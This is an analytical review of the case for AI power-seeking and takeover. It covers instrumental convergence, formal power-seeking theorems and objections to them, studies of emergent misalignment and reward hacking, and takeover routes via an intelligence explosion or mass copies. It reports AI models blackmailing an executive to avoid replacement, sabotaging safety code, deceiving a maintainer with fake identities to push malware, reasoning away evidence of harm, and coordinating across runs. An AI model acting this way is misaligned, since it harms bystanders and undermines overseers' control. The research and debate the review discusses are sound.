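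This is evidence against treating every AI error as a sign of a hidden aim. A takeover would presumably require many consistent steps, and these models became less consistent as they took more steps. But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when variance itself falls. For example, a small model's error might consist of 6 units from bias and 4 from variance, and a larger model's of 1 and 3. Error-incoherence would then rise from 40% to 75%, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance.

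Inconsistency can also be reduced. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Agents acting in the world often can't use this method because they can't undo a step and try again, but the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help.

Hägele and colleagues themselves raise the most important limit of their results. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful reward mis-specification, since each had a clear right answer. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models become more capable. Their results therefore make accidental misaligned aims look less likely, but do little to rule out misaligned aims that training rewards directly. The models also date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

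### Why power would be useful

Bostrom gives the best-known statement of instrumental convergence. He lists five things and argues that achieving them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists in the future can go on working towards its goal.
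- **Keeping its present goals.** An agent that comes to want something else tomorrow will do less for what it wants today.
- **Better thinking.** Improved reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions.
- **Better technology.** More efficient methods produce more of whatever the agent wants from the same materials.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any purpose.

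Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if it has nothing better to do and doesn't have to give up anything it cares about.

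Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of potential partners. Agents that face rivals of similar strength may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, though Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would alter the argument. An agent with a useless final goal might behave well while cooperation served it, but he warns that it would stop as soon as it expected to do better without people.

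Karnofsky extends the reasoning to control of the whole world, which would help with almost any aim. He acknowledges that people who want to be rich don't usually start by trying to take over the world. Most of them couldn't do it, and some wouldn't even if they could, because it would feel wrong. He suspects it would be hard to train AI systems to have such scruples. Developers can penalise attempts to gain power that they detect and stop, but a system might learn only to avoid detection. In Cold Takes, he says he finds this part of his case reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest.

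### The power-seeking theorems

Bostrom's argument is informal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues provided the first formal theory of the tendency. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent takes the actions that earn it the most reward over time. They ask what would be optimal under most reward functions, because people may not know which one a future agent will have.

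An agent choosing between two doors illustrates the argument. The left door leads to end state A, and the right leads to a room from which the agent can reach end state B, C or D. The agent stays in its end state forever and is patient enough that rewards along the way hardly matter.

If each end state's reward is drawn independently at random from the same continuous range, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right-hand door leads to the best end state three times in four. If A stands for being shut down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most randomly chosen rewards, even though none of them gives any special value to survival. If the right-hand door led to 99 end states, avoiding shutdown would be optimal 99 times in 100.

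Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require rewards to be drawn independently. If a set of rewards makes A the best end state, swapping A's reward with B's makes the right door the better choice. Each assignment of rewards that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right door, and no two share a partner. So whatever the reward values are, at least half of the ways of distributing them among the states make the right door at least as good as the left. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

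They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. V\* is the most reward it can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E means the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, end state A has a power of 1/2. The room behind the right door has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three random draws averages 3/4.

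Patience matters because an agent that cared only about its next reward would be equally likely to prefer either door. Turner and colleagues apply their result for patient agents to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

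Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They also note that AI designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

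*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed some of these assumptions by showing that agents need not be optimal to tend to seek power. A decision-making process only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many kinds of process qualify, including some that learn from experience.

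Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar then argued in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that many different goals could explain an agent's good behaviour in training, and that most of these goals might favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Their proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is a random choice among those compatible with training, and that the new situation cannot lead back to any state the agent met in training.

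Two recent papers examine how much this proves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramar do not settle on a precise way to count the reward functions, and suggests restricting the count to finite sets. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question. It also cites Turner's own view that trained systems do not optimise reward. Reward in training might shape a system's habits without becoming its goal.

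Turner has become a prominent critic of similar reasoning. In his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he criticizes arguments that training would probably produce a deceptive system because so many such systems are possible.

### Thorstad's objection

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals and the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

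The argument for existential risk needs the still stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Most people want some money, but few rob banks and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad adds that most people don't pursue world domination both because they expect to fail and because they find the prospect unappealing.

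Misalignment alone does not make an AI system a threat to humanity, since a misaligned system may do only limited damage, like the electrical grid in Carlsmith's example. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it would accept human disempowerment to achieve it. Thorstad finds no existing case of goal misgeneralisation that comes close to this, and notes that many of the cases involve very simple systems.

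Thorstad thinks language models make such extreme errors less likely, and draws on work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. People who raised this worry earlier assumed that developers would have to write down a goal in crude, literal terms. Language models are trained on text about nearly every area of human life and are much better at working out what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered no and explained that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

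Thorstad also objects to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He argues that it mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, which would explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. He also argues that power in the theorem's sense is compatible with benevolence, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would need it too.

Thorstad's next objection is that designers could seemingly remove the danger easily, by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If end state A in the example became 12 such states, the best end state would be behind the left door 12 times in 15, so most agents would enter Dreamland. One might reply that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad agrees, but says that this reply abandons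 counting states, which is how the theorem reached its conclusion about shutdown.

Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us little about how that agent will behave, because its behavior depends on how it came to have its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on the two actions, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to shuffle his values so that he prefers a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

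### How defenders can reply

An AI system can know what people consider wrong without caring about it. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can explain why mass infection would be wrong, but a system that planned to seize power would have reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself says such a system would not reveal its plans. Karnofsky argues that almost any ambitious aim could lead to good behaviour during training, because a capable system would see that it needed to look useful and safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that this behaviour would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the misaligned goals behind it.

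This reply also has a gap, because it assumes that the system already has misaligned goals worth hiding. A language model learns a great deal about human morality from text before developers train it to carry out long projects. Later training might build on that understanding and never produce misaligned goals. General arguments about intelligence cannot settle whether models act on the morality they can explain, so researchers need to test this with experiments.

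A better reply to Thorstad's point about the origins of values starts from what developers now train systems to do. People want AI that can run a business or develop new technology, which requires persistence, planning and a willingness to try unexpected methods. Karnofsky expects developers to reward whatever achieves ambitious results, which he thinks would give systems ambitious unintended aims and habits of acquiring resources. On this account, training selects for power-seeking aims, so it doesn't matter whether aims chosen at random would favour power.

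The researcher Eric Drexler disputes the starting point because, as Bales and colleagues report, he thinks it is possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid products that deceive customers or seize their assets. But they can correct only the behaviour they notice, and a system that pursues a long-term goal has more chances to misbehave in ways that are discovered late.

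Competition makes restraint harder, because a cautious developer could build a scrupulous AI and still lose customers to a less careful rival. Karnofsky imagines two snack companies that each push their AI to outdo the other's, with more addictive snacks, better marketing and more productive staff. Bales and colleagues expect companies and governments to compete similarly over AI itself, and to give safety too little attention as a result. Some developers may also dismiss the danger, as some people dismiss climate change.

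Competition also affects how much evidence the argument needs. Thorstad asks for evidence that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, while Carlsmith's version requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways. With many developers building many systems, even a rare kind of AI could appear. But a single power-seeking system among many well-behaved ones would meet more resistance, so it is harder to show that it would succeed.

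Tarsney (2025) gives the most careful formal reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to an earlier statement of Thorstad's criticisms. He describes an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another allows, and more, a rational agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

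Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each.

An agent might have to choose between ruling out one outcome and raising one outcome's probability to a half. If it is happy with every outcome but one, it should rule that one out, which guarantees success, because the other option would succeed only five times in six. If it cares about just one outcome, it should raise that outcome's probability to a half, because ruling out another would leave it at a third. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice of an agent whose goals we don't know. Tarsney proves that no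 measure of power can rank every pair of options and still make such predictions.

The problem shrinks if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent in Tarsney's model would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to risk too much. An agent with many strong rivals could not hope for anything close to this, and the theory would be little help in predicting its behavior. Power-seeking is therefore most predictable in the case that worries people most, an AI with a good chance of winning. But Tarsney does not argue that real systems will have random goals or that alignment will be hard.

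### Which steps survive

The early steps of the argument are the best supported. Training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend, as the boat and shield cases show, though it is harder to establish that a system has learned a wrong *goal*. High intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, and Tarsney's results add to the support that the theorem of Turner and colleagues gives this claim.

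The argument that AI systems will seek power because it is useful to them remains plausible, especially for a system that consistently pursues long-term aims, has a realistic chance of gaining great power, and lacks strong reasons against taking it. Training for ambitious projects could produce the first condition, and rapid progress might produce the second. Thorstad's objection mostly concerns the third. The theorems, the competition between developers, and GPT-4o's good answers do not settle whether AI systems will have scruples about taking power.

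The last step of the argument, that AI systems would seek power in ways that permanently disempower humanity, therefore remains unproved. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong for sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems, but found the empirical evidence weak. Thorstad has shown that the theory depends on more assumptions than that verdict suggests, though not that those assumptions are false. Whether they hold depends largely on how real systems behave when they could gain from misconduct.

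## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Rose Hadshar's 2023 review for the research group AI Impacts, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, is a useful baseline because it separates observations from arguments. Hadshar read the literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, but nobody sceptical of that risk. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

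Hadshar found many examples of reward mis-specification, some of which had done harm. One AI system used in healthcare had learned to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar knew of no convincing real-world case of power-seeking. She found only toy demonstrations and language models that expressed a wish for power, which they may have copied from their training text.

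The systems of 2023 may not have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, evidence of power-seeking should have started to appear once AI agents could work on hard tasks for hours at a time. They now can, and some have done alarming things.

This behaviour is hard to interpret. A model that does harm may have an aim that outlasts its task, but it may instead be repeating a habit that training rewarded, playing a role that the scenario seems to call for, or misunderstanding its situation. Only a lasting aim fits the usual account of power-seeking, though a strong enough habit could also be dangerous.

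### Tests that tempt a model

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, reports the best-known tests of this kind, which covered 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

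Lynch and colleagues also found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the assigned goal and the company's plans was enough to make some models misbehave. In a related test about leaking secrets, nearly all the models behaved properly when they faced neither.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it was just performing for its examiners. It doesn't rule out role-play altogether, because an inbox containing both a threat and a guilty secret resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model can follow a familiar plot without saying that it is fictional.

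The researchers had deliberately blocked better ways for the models to reach their goals, and they knew of no similar case in ordinary use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, objected to this style of research. They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their animals. They asked for better controls and clearer theories of what the tests measure.

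In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran a new set of simulations on models from six developers. Its researchers were looking for serious misconduct, so their results show what models can be led to do, but not how often they do it. The researchers also describe a real incident outside the simulations. After a volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent may have been imitating the many angry arguments in its training data.

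In all these cases, the model's goal came from its instructions or its current task. A takeover would require many copies of a model to share a goal and keep pursuing it across tasks.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Research on "emergent misalignment" suggests one way a model could acquire a bad disposition that extends beyond a single task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

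The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the users said they wanted it for a computer security class. A model trained on those examples showed almost no wider misconduct, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The original model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly write such code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns of internal activity that corresponded to a misaligned character, and by adjusting these patterns they could make a model behave better or worse. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

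In these experiments, researchers deliberately started with bad data. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used a setup closer to ordinary development. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research in 12% of test runs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

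This is better described as a learned character than as role-play in a single conversation, since the change lasts until someone retrains the model. It is still far from being a plan. A model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer in five is inconsistent and easy to notice. A dangerous version would have to behave well whenever its developers were watching and consistently pursue the same ends the rest of the time.

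### A real attack during a test

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills, which was not designed to tempt them into misconduct. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions targeting real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

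Seventeen of these actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two came from one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, after failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project whose owners had nothing to do with the test. It used several fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

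In some runs, the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which helps explain this behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the mistake made the exercise very difficult and perhaps impossible to solve within the rules. But UK AISI found that agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

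Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It had called the people it was targeting "personas", and a hacking test might be expected to include simulated victims. In October, UK AISI examined this question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a summary of a longer technical study.

### Did the model know?

For the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without a real internet connection, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

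After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These results bear directly on Thorstad's suggestion that language models are unlikely to make extreme errors because they understand what people want. Mythos 5 could give the right judgement when asked and then act against it. This looks most like a habit of finishing the task by any means that nobody has clearly forbidden. A simple factual mistake would not make the model act against its own judgement, and a hidden aim doesn't explain the behaviour very well, since a plain instruction stopped it in 22 out of 25 samples.

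The model's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would let the attack continue. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability can't explain them.

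The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task. The error went in one direction, so in the terms of Hägele and colleagues' study of incoherence, it was mostly bias rather than variance. So long tasks can produce consistent errors as well as erratic ones.

Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

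Anthropic reached similar conclusions about four other incidents. It found three by scanning about 141,000 records of hacking exercises, and the fourth in records that this scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. In each of the four incidents, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models did not all misbehave in the same way.

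- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to recognise a real system. It stood down only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence in a replay.
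- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. This is the closest of the cases to an honest mistake.
- **An unreleased research model** decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its error, though in most reruns it kept attacking.

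Anthropic's investigators at first accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. They later wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it said. The same caution applies to the evidence against Mythos 5, much of which also comes from its written reasoning and answers to questions.

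### Are newer models better behaved?

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the July attack was a fluke by building 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and attacking an outsider offered a way to make progress. Models varied widely in how often they tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
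|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it, and they mostly held back for good reasons. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because the model usually stopped when it ran into practical difficulties. More capable successors could overcome those difficulties, and OpenAI's models attacked more often with each generation in the table.

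The scores also depend heavily on the scenario. In an exercise that Anthropic designed to have no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in Anthropic's tests, compared with 1% or less in AISI's. Each time they misbehaved, they first correctly stated that their environment was simulated.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's simulated exercises, but it appeared much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement is real. Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked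 more freely than it would have attacked real people.

There is some evidence of real improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But models are still recognising tests more often. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that such recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's report on the model gives little indication of whether this made its behaviour better or worse.

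Models have also behaved well when they had a chance to do serious damage. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations in which models act as assistants inside an AI company. In an earlier round with four leading models, the testers confirmed no case of sabotage. Two Claude models often refused to help with safety research, but they did so openly, which is much less worrying than secret sabotage.

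A model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one that probably posed its greatest alignment-related risk, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The company compared the model to a mountain guide whose skill takes climbers to more dangerous places. People give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, so each failure can do more harm.

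### What is missing from a takeover?

The July incident deserves somewhat less weight because UK AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. Semafor points out that AISI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so they were doing as asked, but adds that the lying went against Claude's published constitution, under which it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Although the set-up explains why the agents were looking for a way to break in, it does not explain why one of them invented people to deceive a stranger.

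The incident partly fills the gap that Hadshar's review identified. A deployed agent would need accounts, credentials and influence over people to gain power in the real world, and Mythos 5 tried to get all of these without permission. It sought them as means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. But its goal was to obtain a piece of data in an exercise, and there is no sign that it had any use for what it gained after the exercise ended.

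In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The UK AISI incident was worse in one respect, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. But AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its secure environment or attack AISI's own systems.

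Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes overall that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears in most situations and that the company has missed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, which is a reason to be less confident in the report's conclusion.

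If present systems kept an aim from one task to the next, their behaviour would be much closer to the classic takeover story. A less familiar possibility is that a takeover needs no such aim. If someone gave a far more capable system a task lasting years, such as making a company or a country dominant, the habit of dismissing evidence of harm might be enough. Nobody has tested anything on that scale. In the July incident, the agents were weak enough for ordinary caution to stop them, but UK AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

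## How could AI systems come to control the world's direction?

In the July incident, a software maintainer stopped the worst attack simply by rejecting the code. An AI takeover would require systems that people could no longer stop so easily. Writers describe three ways this could happen. A system that improves itself, or a group of such systems, might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. AI no cleverer than people might become numerous enough to win a conflict. Or people might hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that what they want stops mattering, perhaps without any conflict.

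### A fast lead

In a software-only version of Karnofsky's growth loop, AI systems improve the algorithms that AI runs on, so the same chips support more and better AI researchers, which improve the algorithms further. If progress keeps accelerating this way without extra chips or human staff, the result is a "software intelligence explosion". Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

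Very fast AI progress would widen the gaps between developers. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival began making ten years of progress in one year, its lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Bostrom argues that a system far ahead of everyone else could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons well enough to overpower all opposition. Its developers would have that power if they still controlled the system, but a misaligned system could use it for its own aims.

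Some people in the industry expect AI to take over AI research soon. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Progress could slow even with AI doing all the work, because each discovery leaves harder ones to make.

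Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what the loop needs to keep going. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Progress in one cannot replace progress in the other. Any number of first-year students could not do the work of one outstanding researcher, and a brilliant AI would change little if there were only enough chips to run a few copies.

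The model puts a ceiling on what AI labour can achieve while people still have to do some of the tasks. If people must do a share *h* of them, research output can never exceed

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone, however many AI systems help. The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If half the tasks need people, unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive. If a tenth do, the limit is about 370 times.

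For each kind of progress, Tadepalli then estimates how many times it doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. An explosion requires both numbers to be greater than 1. He bases the capability estimate on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. That estimate is 3.45, well above 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

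An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects how poorly researchers have measured it.

### The shortage of computing power

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments and for training new models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the fast route.

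The objection fails if extra thought can make up for missing experiments. With more researchers, a lab could choose its experiments better or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted their spending from researchers towards computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to pay. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour and computing power can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

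Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two reasonable models. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But frontier experiments have grown along with AI models, so Whitfill and Wu also counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. That elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced.

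Their data cannot settle which model is right. They had 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research used a third as much computing power as its training runs, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds the bottleneck argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. Forethought has examined whether a lack of training data would halt the acceleration and doubts that it would, even though today's AI might need millions of examples of each job.

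Even a runaway lead in software would not immediately bring a lead in factories, power stations or weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects rapid technological progress to lead to equally rapid industrial growth, but allows that extra research may take a few years to produce new technology. In the meantime, a misaligned system would depend on an economy run largely by people, who could cut off its supplies if they realised what was happening.

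### Winning by numbers

AI systems might not need to be cleverer than people to take control of the world's direction, if there were enough of them. In Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely appears around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained it can run a huge number of copies.

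1. Training takes 10³⁰ operations (single arithmetic steps).
2. Running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
3. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took three months, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

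Karnofsky took his inputs from a forecasting report by Cotra but changed two of its central figures, which raised the total. He assumed that each copy would need a tenth as much computing power to run, and he assumed ten times as much computing power for training in 2036. Without those changes, the same division gives about 3 million copies. He notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give more than 300 million, but only because they involve a much larger training run at a later date.

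Karnofsky compares copies of an AI system to a large population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The copies would be vulnerable because humans could switch off their servers. He thinks they would mostly behave well while people put them to work throughout the economy, then look for human allies and for hardware that humans couldn't shut down. Keeping the number of copies small would not remove the danger, since a single escaped copy could multiply on rented machines and would face little competition for them.

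All this assumes that the systems want to defeat humanity and work together to do it. Karnofsky stipulates both to ask whether they would succeed. The conclusion depends less on the exact number of copies than on these assumptions. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique by a self-described non-specialist, finds an AI takeover plausible even without hundreds of millions of copies.

### What has changed since 2022

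The likely date has moved earlier. Clark's prediction and the AI Futures Project's forecasts both point to the late 2020s for AI that can do most of the work of AI research, though this is a narrower ability than doing any remote job. By Karnofsky's reasoning, an earlier date would mean a smaller training run and therefore fewer copies of the AI.

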